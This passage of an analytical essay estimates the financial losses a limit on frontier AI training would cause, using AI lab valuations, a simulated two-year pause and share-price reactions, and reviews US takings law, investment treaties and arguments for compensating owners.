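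Anthropic's reported loss is even less useful. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing agreements, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these were convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, so they became more valuable as Anthropic did. Anthropic spent only about $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, so Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* cannot be right to attribute that period's $80 billion loss largely to computing costs.

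A lower bound avoids these problems. Suppose a lab kept its present revenue forever and had no costs. No real lab could do that well without growing, so anything investors pay above the value of that revenue must depend on growth. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives a market value of $1.75 trillion at $97.17 a share. The shares reached $110.76 on 1 December, which made the company worth $2.0 trillion.

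| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.27 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Annualized revenue | $50 billion | $68 billion |
| Valuation ÷ revenue | 25 | 29 |
| Value of present revenue with no costs (10% to 8%) | $500–625 billion | $680–850 billion |
| Smallest share that depends on growth | 51–60% | 57–66% |
| Share that depends on growth if 40% of revenue is profit | 80–84% | 83–86% |

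The 40% margin is illustrative. Anthropic spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, but it also has to pay for staff, sales, free users and taxes. Between $1.8 trillion and $2.8 trillion of the two labs' combined value depends on growth.

Some of that growth could happen without larger training runs. If Anthropic moved all its research chips to serving customers, tripling its capacity, its revenue at present prices would be around $200 billion a year. With a 40% margin, the resulting profits would be worth $0.8 trillion at a discount rate of 10% and $1.0 trillion at 8%, so a cap on the size of training runs would cost shareholders 49% to 59% of the company's value.

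This calculation assumes that prices hold, which a size cap would make harder. As the computation needed for a given capability fell, smaller rivals could catch up with the leading models and undercut them. A lab's customers might also lose interest if its models stopped improving. NDTV Profit's *Double Whammy?* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes much of OpenAI's stagnation to the sluggish debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

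However, OpenAI's trouble may have more to do with competition than with overall demand. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thinks customers are probably switching AI providers, since Anthropic's revenue is still growing well. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on the day shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell. If every lab were under the same limit, customers would have less reason to switch for a better model, and a lab with a good product could keep them longer than if it alone stopped scaling.

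Large commitments make the labs especially vulnerable to a halt in growth. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than its current annual revenue, and Business Today reports that more than $450 billion is due by 2030. Anthropic can pay for a while, because it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and raised about $79 billion more from its share sale in November. Without growth, it would then have to renegotiate or default, and its shareholders could lose everything even though its models still earned money.

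The valuations are unstable. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion. In late November the shares briefly fell below $83, and by 1 December they had risen by a third. The value Anthropic would have without a limit therefore changed by about $500 billion in roughly a week, which is a large fraction of any loss a government might try to measure.

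### A simulation of a two-year pause

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey published a model of an AI pause on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all data centers above a certain power.

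McCluskey assumes that the pause immediately cuts spending on training by 90% and slows progress in AI capabilities to a fifth of its normal speed. Some of the freed computing goes to inference, because it becomes cheaper. Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, while robotics affects the economy about as much as it would have without the pause. After 2030, capabilities improve at half the speed they would have without regulation. His pause affects training much as a freeze would, but it does not ban new chips.

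The median version of the model gives these results:

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

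The fall is about $20 trillion immediately and $12.7 trillion after one year. McCluskey labels the total "S&P 500", but it includes frontier labs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is in that index.

Much of the difference between the two dates comes from a brief overreaction that McCluskey expects as investors become more cautious and those who borrowed to buy shares have to sell. Companies outside AI would lose $4.2 trillion at first and recover almost all of it within a year. A government that based compensation on the first day's prices would pay for losses caused by this overreaction.

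Lower interest rates would also offset some of the loss from a pause. In the model, rates in 2029 are about 7% with a pause and 11% without one, because an unrestricted boom would increase demand for capital. A company with a steady profit of $10 billion a year is worth $143 billion at a discount rate of 7% but only $91 billion at 11%. A pause could therefore raise the value of some companies that do not depend on AI. The growth value formula leaves out this effect when it uses the same discount rate in both cases.

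McCluskey's percentages, applied to valuations in early December, imply an immediate loss of $1.9 trillion for Nvidia and $2.2 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Both figures are within the ranges that the simpler calculations give, but this is weak support for either method, since both assume that most of the value comes from growth.

### How the assumptions affect the result

McCluskey tests the model by changing his assumptions. The first figure in each pair is for the assumption least harmful to share prices, and the second is for the most harmful.

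| Assumption | Fall in S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5–31.8% | 26.8–40.4% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training | 22.2–31.2% | 26.3–38.9% |
| How fast computing could grow (40% or 80% a year) | 24.1–30.8% | 29.0–38.4% |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5–30.3% | 29.5–37.7% |
| Length of the pause (1 or 4 years) | 27.5–29.6% | 33.7–36.7% |
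| How many easy tasks AI has yet to take on | 27.1–28.4% | 33.2–34.9% |

In this model, the S&P 500 falls 18.9% if AI is less central to growth and less dependent on new training, and 35.9% if it is more central and more dependent. The rules investors expect after 2030 matter more to them than the two-year pause itself. A pause of four years instead of one adds about two percentage points to the fall, while strict rather than weak regulation after the pause adds almost six.

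The ranges probably understate the real uncertainty. McCluskey varies how fast computing grows and how much AI drives the economy, but he reports no test that directly varies his assumption that, without a pause, annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) would rise gradually to 30% by 2040. This is closer to what he thinks markets would predict in 2028 than to his own estimate, and he thinks growth could be even faster. Revenue in what he calls the high-growth AI segment would rise from $350 billion in 2025 to over $200 trillion in 2040, more than current annual world output.

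In the model, a pause reduces revenue on this path by about $543 trillion before discounting. Of that, 88% falls between 2036 and 2040, and 0.3% falls in the two years of the pause. An owner who claimed such a figure as a loss would mostly be seeking compensation for revenue that depends on an unprecedented boom a decade from now.

The model also gives an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion, which is impossible because the four AI sectors are worth only $37 trillion before the pause. The model's own table shows them losing $15.8 trillion. The $839.5 trillion figure is 7.5 times the present value of all the revenue lost through 2040, which McCluskey puts at $111.9 trillion. He seems to have multiplied that sum by a ratio of company value to yearly revenue. Such a ratio already accounts for revenue in later years, so applying it to a 13-year total counts the same future revenue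 many times. If a fifth of the lost revenue were profit, the present value of the lost profit would be $22 trillion, which is of the same order as the loss in the table.

McCluskey also assumes that share prices before the pause are not inflated. Nvidia's fall since October suggests that they might be, and if so, part of the loss would have happened without a pause. He acknowledges that his numbers "depend on some fairly arbitrary assumptions", and considers the most controversial to be his belief that AI's power will surprise both markets and voters, mainly in 2027. His sales of 1% to 2% of his AI shares a week are evidence that he takes the risk seriously, but they do little to support his estimate of the fall.

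### The market reaction of 14 September 2026

Share prices offer a way to avoid forecasting the economy to 2040. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed permanent independent evaluators with access to labs similar to employees', safety coordination among the leading companies, and more international cooperation. According to Asianet Newsable, he stressed that he was not asking for a halt to training. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the proposal.

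On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 3% to $210.96, AMD's fell 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, fell 11%. Samsung lost 3.8% in Seoul, and the memory maker SK Hynix lost over 5%.

Because a share price already includes the chance of a limit, it falls when a limit becomes more likely. If nothing else changes, the fall equals the rise in probability times the loss that the limit would cause. Dividing by the rise gives the loss:

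> loss if limited = observed fall ÷ rise in the probability of a limit

Nobody knows how much the probability rose, so the table below works the formula for several possibilities.

| Rise in probability | Nvidia (fell 3%) | Intel (fell 6%) | SoftBank (fell 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 300% | 600% | 1,100% |
| 3 points | 100% | 200% | 367% |
| 6 points | 50% | 100% | 183% |
| 11 points | 27% | 55% | 100% |
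| 20 points | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| 50 points | 6% | 12% | 22% |

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so if fear of a limit caused all of Nvidia's fall, the probability of a limit must have risen by at least 3 points. If investors had already put that probability at 10%, a rise of 2.7 points would be enough, because the price already included part of the loss. The fall alone doesn't set a minimum loss. For example, if the probability rose by 50 points, the limit would cost Nvidia only 6% of its value.

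Comparing the three companies gives a tighter bound, because the probability of a limit rose by the same amount for all of them. If that rise explains Intel's whole fall, it was at least 6 percentage points, and Nvidia would lose at most 50% of its value under a limit, or $2.6 trillion at its September value. If it also explains SoftBank's whole fall, it was at least 11 points, and Nvidia would lose at most 27%, or $1.4 trillion. That would contradict McCluskey's 56% for semiconductors. But Intel sells far fewer AI accelerators than Nvidia, so it would be odd for fear of a limit on frontier AI to hurt its shares twice as much. Something else probably affected at least some of these prices.

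### Other news on the same day

OpenAI's delayed listing is the most obvious alternative explanation for SoftBank's fall. In an interview published on Saturday, Altman called this an "ill-advised moment" to go public and ruled out a listing in 2026. A delay makes it harder for SoftBank to sell its OpenAI shares and for OpenAI to raise money for computing, so it could also have hurt chipmakers. The effect of the delay is hard to separate from the effect of fear of a limit, because Altman gave safety as his reason for waiting.

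Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week for the first time in more than three years, according to Mint. Share prices should already have reflected the expected rate increase, so it could explain Monday's fall only if investors had become more worried about rates over the weekend.

Statements by President Trump and the Chinese government probably made a binding international limit less likely, since it would need both governments. Trump dismissed the risks and defended his light regulation of AI, writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". The Chinese government called the concerns "fearmongering". Suppose Amodei's essay raised the probability of a limit by 10 points and these statements then lowered it by 5. Nvidia's 3% fall would then reflect a net rise of 5 points, implying a loss of 60% if a limit were imposed.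 Dividing the fall by 10 points would give an incorrect estimate of 30%.

Economists usually try to remove general market movements from such an estimate. At the day's lows, Nvidia was down 4.3% and the S&P 500 was down 0.6%, according to Mint. MarketBeat gives Nvidia a beta of 2.21, which means its shares tend to move 2.21% when the market moves 1%. The market's 0.6% fall would then account for about 1.3 percentage points of Nvidia's fall and leave 3.0 unexplained. This correction may remove too much, because the same worries about AI helped pull down the index.

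The formula also assumes that investors were considering only one kind of limit. Amodei's proposals included no size cap, freeze or shutdown, and many investors may have expected only a voluntary slowdown. If they thought a mild slowdown had become 20 percentage points more likely and would reduce Nvidia's value by 5%, that would account for one point of the 3% fall. If the other two points came from a 4-point rise in the chance of a freeze, the freeze would reduce Nvidia's value by 50%. Dividing the whole fall by the total rise of 24 points gives 12.5%, which overstates the loss from a slowdown and understates the loss from a freeze.

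Several analysts expected little effect. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no "material slowdown", and analysts pointed out that current models could keep serving customers during a pause. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) quoted market watchers who expected chipmakers' shares to suffer in the near term but saw limited long-term impact, because demand for computing still exceeded supply. If they were right and a pause would cost Nvidia only 10% of its value, its 3% fall implies that the probability of a pause rose by 30 points. That rise is implausibly large for an essay that did not call for a pause, so either a pause would cost Nvidia more than 10% or much of the fall had other causes.

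Nvidia's shares were back at a record about three weeks later. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) credits strong revenue guidance and the largest share buyback in history. Investors may have become less worried about limits, but good news about the company could have raised the share price even if they thought a limit was just as likely as on 14 September.

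The September signal was also small compared with the effect of other news about Nvidia. The 3% fall took about $160 billion off its market value. When Huang resigned in November (he has since returned), the company lost just under $600 billion in a week, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Resignation Triggers $883B Market Cap Loss, Wall Street Falls* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars). Only days earlier, the Democratic victories in the midterms had raised fears of restrictions on new data centers, so those weeks are even less useful for measuring the cost of a limit.

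The calculation can also be run backward. If McCluskey's 56% is right for Nvidia, September's fall corresponds to a rise of about 5 points in the probability of his kind of pause. McCluskey lists several related questions on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, including one on whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on 1 January 2028. Comparing that question's price before and after the weekend of the essay would give a rough estimate of how much the probability changed. But McCluskey has been modestly bidding up the prices of these questions, and if one trader can move them, they are a poor guide to what Nvidia's shareholders believed.

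## Which losses give owners a legal claim

Most of the losses estimated so far would give their owners no right to compensation. US law matters most because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Under US law, a claim often depends more on how the government caused the loss than on its size. Owners have a strong claim if the government physically takes their chips, but almost none if the chips only earn less. No court has yet ruled on a limit on AI training, so predictions have to rely on older cases about beer, steel, raisins and beachfront lots.

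### The two American tests

The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. Until 1922 the Supreme Court applied the clause almost entirely to physical seizure and damage. That year the Court held in *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* that a regulation can also be a taking if it "goes too far". Courts now use two main tests to decide whether a regulation has gone too far.

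The usual test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it, and the Court decided that the city owed nothing. Judges who apply the test weigh three factors:

- how much of the property's value the rule destroys
- whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment
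- the "character" of the government's action, such as how closely it resembles an ordinary seizure.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of the third factor "often mysterious". The law review article *Per Se Non-Takings* notes that owners usually lose under this test. In *CCA Associates*, a 2011 housing case, a federal appeals court found an 18% loss too small and said it knew of no taking where the loss was below 50%.

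The second test applies when a rule makes property worthless. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then banned him from building houses there. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule that destroys all economic use of land requires compensation, however good the reason for it, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade the use. But the Court also warned that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make them worthless. Chips are movable goods, so their owners may not be able to rely on *Lucas* even after a total loss.

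Under either test, a court must first decide what the property is. Courts normally look at the whole asset, although a neocloud under a size cap would want to define the property as the right to train large models, which the cap would destroy completely. If a cluster worth $15 million before the cap is still worth $11 million for inference, its owner has lost 27%, far below the level at which courts have found takings.

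An owner who wins a claim receives the fair market value of what the government took, generally without extra payment for lost business. If a shutdown order strands a cluster worth $15 million, its owner may recover either almost the full amount or nothing. A claim against the federal government is usually for money, so the limit would stay in force while the owner sued.

### Beer, feathers, steel and gold

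Governments have often banned a profitable activity without compensating the owners. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, before the state banned beer. The brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else, so the ban stranded at least $7,500, or 75% of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that he was owed nothing, because a legislature may forbid uses of property that it validly declares harmful to health, morals or safety. A government would defend a limit on AI in much the same way. Since *Lucas*, however, a legislature's declaration of harm is no longer enough by itself when land loses all its value.

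Lost profits are an even weaker basis for a claim. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of feathers from eagles and other protected birds, even in artifacts that traders had bought legally before the ban. The traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them, and the Court called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim. A lab that could keep and run its old models but not train better ones would be in a similar position.

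*Omnia v. United States* (1923) has similar implications for chipmakers. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire production for the First World War. The Court denied Omnia compensation for its lost bargain because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. Under a freeze, Nvidia would have an even weaker case, because the government would not take the chips but only stop customers from installing them.

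Temporary bans rarely create a claim by themselves. A planning agency stopped almost all building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote new rules. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as an automatic taking, partly because land regains its value when a ban ends. The government could easily defend a delay of 60 to 90 days in using a new AI model. A freeze of several years would be harder to defend because AI chips, unlike land, may be obsolete before it ends. Thirty-two months is 44% of a chip's life on a six-year depreciation schedule.

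The closest precedent for a freeze may be a 1942 wartime order that closed American gold mines to free workers and equipment for more urgent mining. The owners kept their mines but could not work them, and in *Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court found no taking. It stressed that war demands strict control of resources, an argument that would be harder for a government to make in peacetime. A government might also argue that an emergency excuses it from paying compensation. The Court denied compensation to oil companies whose terminals in Manila were destroyed by American forces as the Japanese army approached, but that danger was hours or days away. A shutdown that officials had negotiated for a year would not look like the same kind of emergency.

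### Raisins and pesticide secrets

The result is different when the government takes possession of goods. The federal government once supported raisin prices by making growers set aside part of their crop, as much as 47% in one season, for a reserve that it controlled. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that this was a taking, for which the government must pay, even though growers kept a right to any profit left over after the government sold the reserve. The government may be able to limit production without paying, although the Court acknowledged that such a limit could hurt growers just as much.

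Lenders can have a claim too. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a shipbuilder defaulted on a contract for 11 Navy boats, and the government took the unfinished hulls and materials. Unpaid suppliers had liens on some of the materials. The seizure made those liens worthless, and the Court ordered compensation. A lender with a security interest in a neocloud's chips could cite the case if the government seized them, but probably not if the chips only lost value.

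Information can also be property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned data that pesticide companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that if a company submitted data while the law promised secrecy, the agency could not use it to approve rival products without compensation. Musser also describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made cigarette ingredients public. One judge in the majority considered publication a total loss of the secret, while the other thought the total-loss rule covered only land and decided the case under *Penn Central*.

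### Five assets under three limits

These cases suggest the following strengths for a claim in the United States:

| Asset | Size cap | Freeze | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very weak | Weak if the owner keeps using them, strong if the government takes them | Uncertain if they sit idle, strong if the government collects them |
| Site | Very weak | Weak, somewhat stronger for an unfinished building | Weak if it has another use |
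| Supply contract | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Model weights | Very weak | Weak unless secrets leak | Uncertain if the owner must delete them, strong if the government takes or publishes them |
| Share price | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own |

A freeze might raise the value of chips, leaving their owners with no loss to claim. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make some small owners move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Those owners could cite *Horne*, but they would keep most of the chips' usefulness, so any payment might be small.

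An order to destroy chips is harder to classify. In 2018 the federal government told owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy them or hand them in. A court rejected the owners' claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because a ban on machine guns had limited their ownership rights from the start. Buyers of AI chips face no such ban, so a government planning to order chips destroyed would be wise to budget for compensation.

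A site can serve other tenants, and its grid connection may be its most valuable part. Stationing inspectors there permanently could give the owner a separate claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by giving union organizers regular access to their land. But the Court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections, and an inspector checking what a cluster computes would probably fall within that exception.

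The law is least settled on model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Musser argues that trade secret law is often their only legal protection, because no human wrote them and patents seldom fit. Under a size cap, the owner keeps the secret and can still sell access to the model. The MIRI draft, though, would put American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a leak could permanently destroy the secret. Musser advises regulators who collect secrets not to promise confidentiality, because the owner's claim in *Monsanto* depended on such a promise. That advice is sensible for consumer information but poor for weights, because anyone who obtained them could run or modify the model outside the limit.

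Shareholders normally have no separate claim when a rule makes their company less valuable, even if a freeze halves the share price. Confiscating half their shares would be different, although it would cost them just as much. Senator Sanders has proposed taking 50% of the stock of major AI companies, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that this would plainly be a taking, even if he calls it a tax. Despite its strong defense of property, the article accepts that the government may restrict dangerous uses of AI.

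### xAI's claim against California

An AI company has already brought a takings claim against a rule much milder than a limit on frontier AI. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing that the summary would destroy its trade secrets without compensation. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries (Hattingh 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

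On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that details about training data could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI "not likely to succeed" on its takings claim as presented. xAI had described the industry in general instead of identifying its own secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies use overlapping datasets, and did not allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

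xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed skeptical, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, reports Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the takings claim itself is still open.

The March ruling is little help in predicting whether a government must pay for a limit, because xAI lost for lack of detail. If inspectors had copied a company's weights, the company could easily say which secret it had lost. Hattingh's argument about expectations would matter more. He thinks a company in such a new industry could not reasonably assume it would stay unregulated. If a court agreed, owners of clusters would have a weak case on the second *Penn Central* factor too. But in *Monsanto* the Court found that companies in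 industries with a long history of regulation should also expect new rules. If new and long-regulated industries must both expect regulation, the law would protect few investors' expectations, and a judge might hesitate to go that far.

### Who can use an investment treaty

Foreign owners may have a second route to a legal claim. In at least 2,608 investment treaties and trade agreements with investment chapters, governments promise each other's investors fair treatment and compensation for expropriation. Many of these agreements let investors bring claims before an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) advises data center investors on how to use them. The firm sells this work, so it benefits if investors believe that the risk is serious and that treaties can help, although its note is careful about the treaties' limits.

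A company usually cannot use an investment treaty against its own government, because each state makes its promises to the other's investors. Microsoft could not use one against the United States over a campus in Virginia. It might set up a foreign subsidiary to hold the campus, but many treaties exclude companies with no real business in the country they claim as home. A tribunal may also reject a claim if the owner reorganized after the dispute became foreseeable. Philip Morris lost a case against Australia in 2015 because it had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain cigarette packaging.

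Several important foreign investors in American AI, including SoftBank and TSMC, have no treaty to use either, because the United States has no investment treaty that would let a company from Japan, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates bring such a claim. Its trade agreement with South Korea does allow claims, and Samsung has chip factories in Texas. But that agreement has a security exception, and if the United States invokes it, the tribunal must accept that it applies. A government that limits AI to prevent a catastrophe would have good reason to invoke it.

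Treaties matter more for foreign-owned data centers in other countries. Tribunals generally let governments regulate if the rules serve a genuine public purpose and don't discriminate. Quinn Emanuel considers promises to a particular investor a much better basis for a claim than general promotional statements. When Spain cut the guaranteed prices it had offered renewable power producers, it faced more than 50 claims, and investors with assurances about a named plant did better than those who relied only on a general law.

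A government may owe compensation even for a justified pause if it handles the pause badly. Ontario suspended offshore wind development, citing scientific uncertainty, although the American-owned company Windstream already had a contract to sell power from a planned wind farm. A tribunal found that the province had done little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the status of Windstream's project unresolved, and Canada had to pay 25.2 million Canadian dollars. A government that froze construction of a foreign-owned data center would be less likely to owe compensation if it set dates for review and told owners what would happen to their permits.

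### Money spent or expected profits

A tribunal that finds a breach still has to value the loss. It can award the money the investor spent, or use a discounted cash flow, which adds up expected future profits after reducing each for delay and risk:

> value = sum over future years of expected profit in year *t* ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

World Bank guidelines from 1992 recommend using discounted cash flow to value businesses with a proven record of profit. When there is no such record, tribunals often award the money the owner spent, though not consistently.

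In *Bear Creek v. Peru*, after long local protests, the government revoked the decree that allowed a Canadian company to develop the Santa Ana silver mine. The tribunal ruled that this was an indirect expropriation. Bear Creek claimed about $522 million, but in 2017 the tribunal awarded it $18.2 million, based on what the company had spent, because the mine had never operated, lacked important permits and faced strong opposition.

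*Tethyan v. Pakistan* had the opposite outcome, although this mine had never operated either. Tethyan, an Australian company, had spent more than $220 million exploring the Reko Diq copper and gold deposit when the province of Balochistan refused it a mining lease. In 2019 the tribunal used a discounted cash flow and awarded about $4.1 billion in damages, more than 18 times what Tethyan said it had invested, plus $1.75 billion in interest. Pakistan later settled under a deal that revived the project.

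The tribunal in *Tethyan* could use a detailed feasibility study and the world market price of the metal. AI clusters have a rental price, but for H100s it rose almost 40% in five months. If a campus has signed customers for five years, a tribunal might value those contracts from expected profits. For later years, it would have to guess future chip prices and demand. An unfinished campus without a customer looks more like Bear Creek's mine, for which the tribunal based compensation on money spent rather than expected profits.

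*Rockhopper v. Italy* arose from an environmental ban on new drilling near Italy's coast, which stopped Rockhopper, a British company, from producing oil at the Ombrina Mare field in the Adriatic. In 2022 a tribunal awarded the company about €184 million plus interest, based on what the field would have been worth rather than what Rockhopper had spent. Italy had already left the Energy Charter Treaty, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. In June 2025 a review committee annulled the award because an arbitrator had not disclosed an old criminal case against him. The committee did not find that the ban was lawful or that the amount was too high, and this kind of annulment leaves an investor free to claim again.

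Investors who win damages against a state usually get paid. According to a study cited by Quinn Emanuel, after tribunals at the World Bank's arbitration center awarded damages, states complied or settled in about 90% of the cases with a known outcome. Spain is an exception, with at least $1.3 billion in unpaid awards.

European property law protects domestic companies too. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds countries outside the European Union, a state that takes property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. A state that only controls how property is used must strike a "fair balance" between the owner and the public, which may require payment. After Britain banned handguns in 1997, a gun distributor called Ian Edgar claimed compensation for its lost business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the claim in 2000, partly because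 future income is not property until someone has earned it or has an enforceable right to it. An AI lab would have the same difficulty claiming for profits from models it had not yet trained. National constitutions can protect owners more, as Germany's did for nuclear plant operators when the constitutional court ruled on the country's phase-out.

### The case for paying only reliance losses

A legislature may pay more than courts require. One natural compromise is to pay reliance losses (the money already spent) but not expectation losses (the profits hoped for). The distinction comes from contract law, where Lon Fuller and William Perdue made it famous in 1936. The argument for the compromise has five premises:

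1. The public should pay for a measure that benefits everyone, instead of leaving a few owners to bear the cost.
2. An owner who spent money on a lawful activity has lost something it had, while an owner who expected a profit has lost something it never had.
3. People are entitled to the profit from a bargain only if someone promised it to them, and governments never promised that frontier training would stay lawful.
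4. Nobody is entitled to profit from putting others in serious danger.
5. Officials can check spending against invoices, while estimates of future profit can differ by trillions of dollars.

The government should pay owners what they spent, minus what they have recovered or can still recover, and nothing for lost profits.

The first premise, which the Supreme Court stated in *Armstrong*, supports some compensation but does not favor one kind of loss over the other. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the price of an asset already includes expected profit. An early Nvidia employee may hold shares that cost almost nothing, while a pension fund may have bought the same shares at October's record price. When the price falls, the employee loses an expected gain and the fund loses money it spent. A scheme that compensated only the fund would reward owners for buying late.

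The third premise fails where a government made a promise. At least 36 American states had tax incentives for data centers in 2025. A tax break encourages a company to build in one state instead of another, but it doesn't guarantee that training will stay legal. A written agreement with a particular company might come close. The fourth premise may exclude too much, since the harmfulness of an activity could also rule out compensation for the money spent on it. The Court took that view of Mugler's brewery. An argument for compensating reliance losses therefore needs a further premise, either that the owner did not know the activity was dangerous or that the state had previously accepted the danger.

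The fifth premise is the most persuasive, because growth value can change by trillions of dollars in two months. But even reliance losses need a rule for how much the owner has already recovered. The H100 bought in mid-2024 has a book value of $16,450. At $2.35 an hour, it would have earned its owner about $41,000 after running costs by the end of 2026, which may be enough to pay for the chip and its share of the server. The owner can claim $16,450 if officials subtract depreciation from the original cost, but little or nothing if they subtract earnings.

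### Overbuilding

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) makes the best-known economic argument against compensation. An owner who knows that the government will pay for anything it takes has no reason to consider the chance of a taking before building, and may build things that society would be better off without.

Suppose a neocloud can buy a cluster for $100 million. The cluster will be worth $120 million if no limit comes and $10 million if one does, and the chance of a limit is 30%. The neocloud's expected value depends on what the government will pay:

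| Compensation | No limit (70%) | Limit (30%) | Expected value | Does the neocloud buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | $10 million | $87 million | No |
| Reliance loss | $120 million | $100 million | $114 million | Yes |
| Full loss of value | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million | Yes |

The cluster costs $100 million and has an expected value of $87 million, so nobody should buy it. Either kind of compensation makes the purchase profitable, and the taxpayer bears the risk. This is a serious problem for the compromise. If *p* is the probability of a limit, *V* the cluster's value without one and *C* its cost, a neocloud that can recover its costs will buy whenever

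> (1 − p) × V + p × C > C

which simplifies to *V* > *C*. The probability of a limit drops out, exactly as it does with full compensation. Paying only reliance losses would make the bill smaller, but it would not discourage overbuilding.

The argument assumes that the government adopts a limit only when its benefits justify the cost. A government that never has to pay compensation may ignore the cost and adopt limits too readily. But if every new data center increases the compensation the government would owe, companies can make a limit less likely by building more of them.

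A fixed payment avoids some of these problems. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro show that compensation does not distort investment if the amount does not depend on what the owner builds. A government could pay only for equipment that owners had bought or ordered by a certain date, so that later purchases would not increase the payment.

### Risk already in the price

Louis Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), compares changes in law with other business risks. A neocloud cannot prevent Nvidia from releasing a better chip any more than it can prevent a new law, yet the government does not compensate it when its old chips lose value. Investors can spread both risks over many companies, and they pay less for assets that carry them.

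A buyer who paid less because of the risk of a limit has already been compensated for that risk. Suppose a cluster sells for $12.9 million instead of $15 million because investors see a 30% chance of a limit that would strand $7 million of its value. The $2.1 million discount compensates the buyer for taking the risk. If the limit comes and the government pays the full $7 million, the buyer ends up with $15 million in total and has kept the discount without bearing the risk.

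American courts might do that if they found a taking. They normally value property as if the government's project had not affected its price, and many investment treaties have a similar rule for expropriations that become known in advance. The rule stops a government from announcing a taking, waiting for the price to fall and then paying less. But it also gives a windfall to anyone who bought after the announcement.

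Kaplow's argument is less convincing for owners who bought before anyone took the risk seriously, because they got no discount for it. Large investors may have diversified, but a neocloud's founders and the town that depends on its taxes probably have not.

### Demoralized investors

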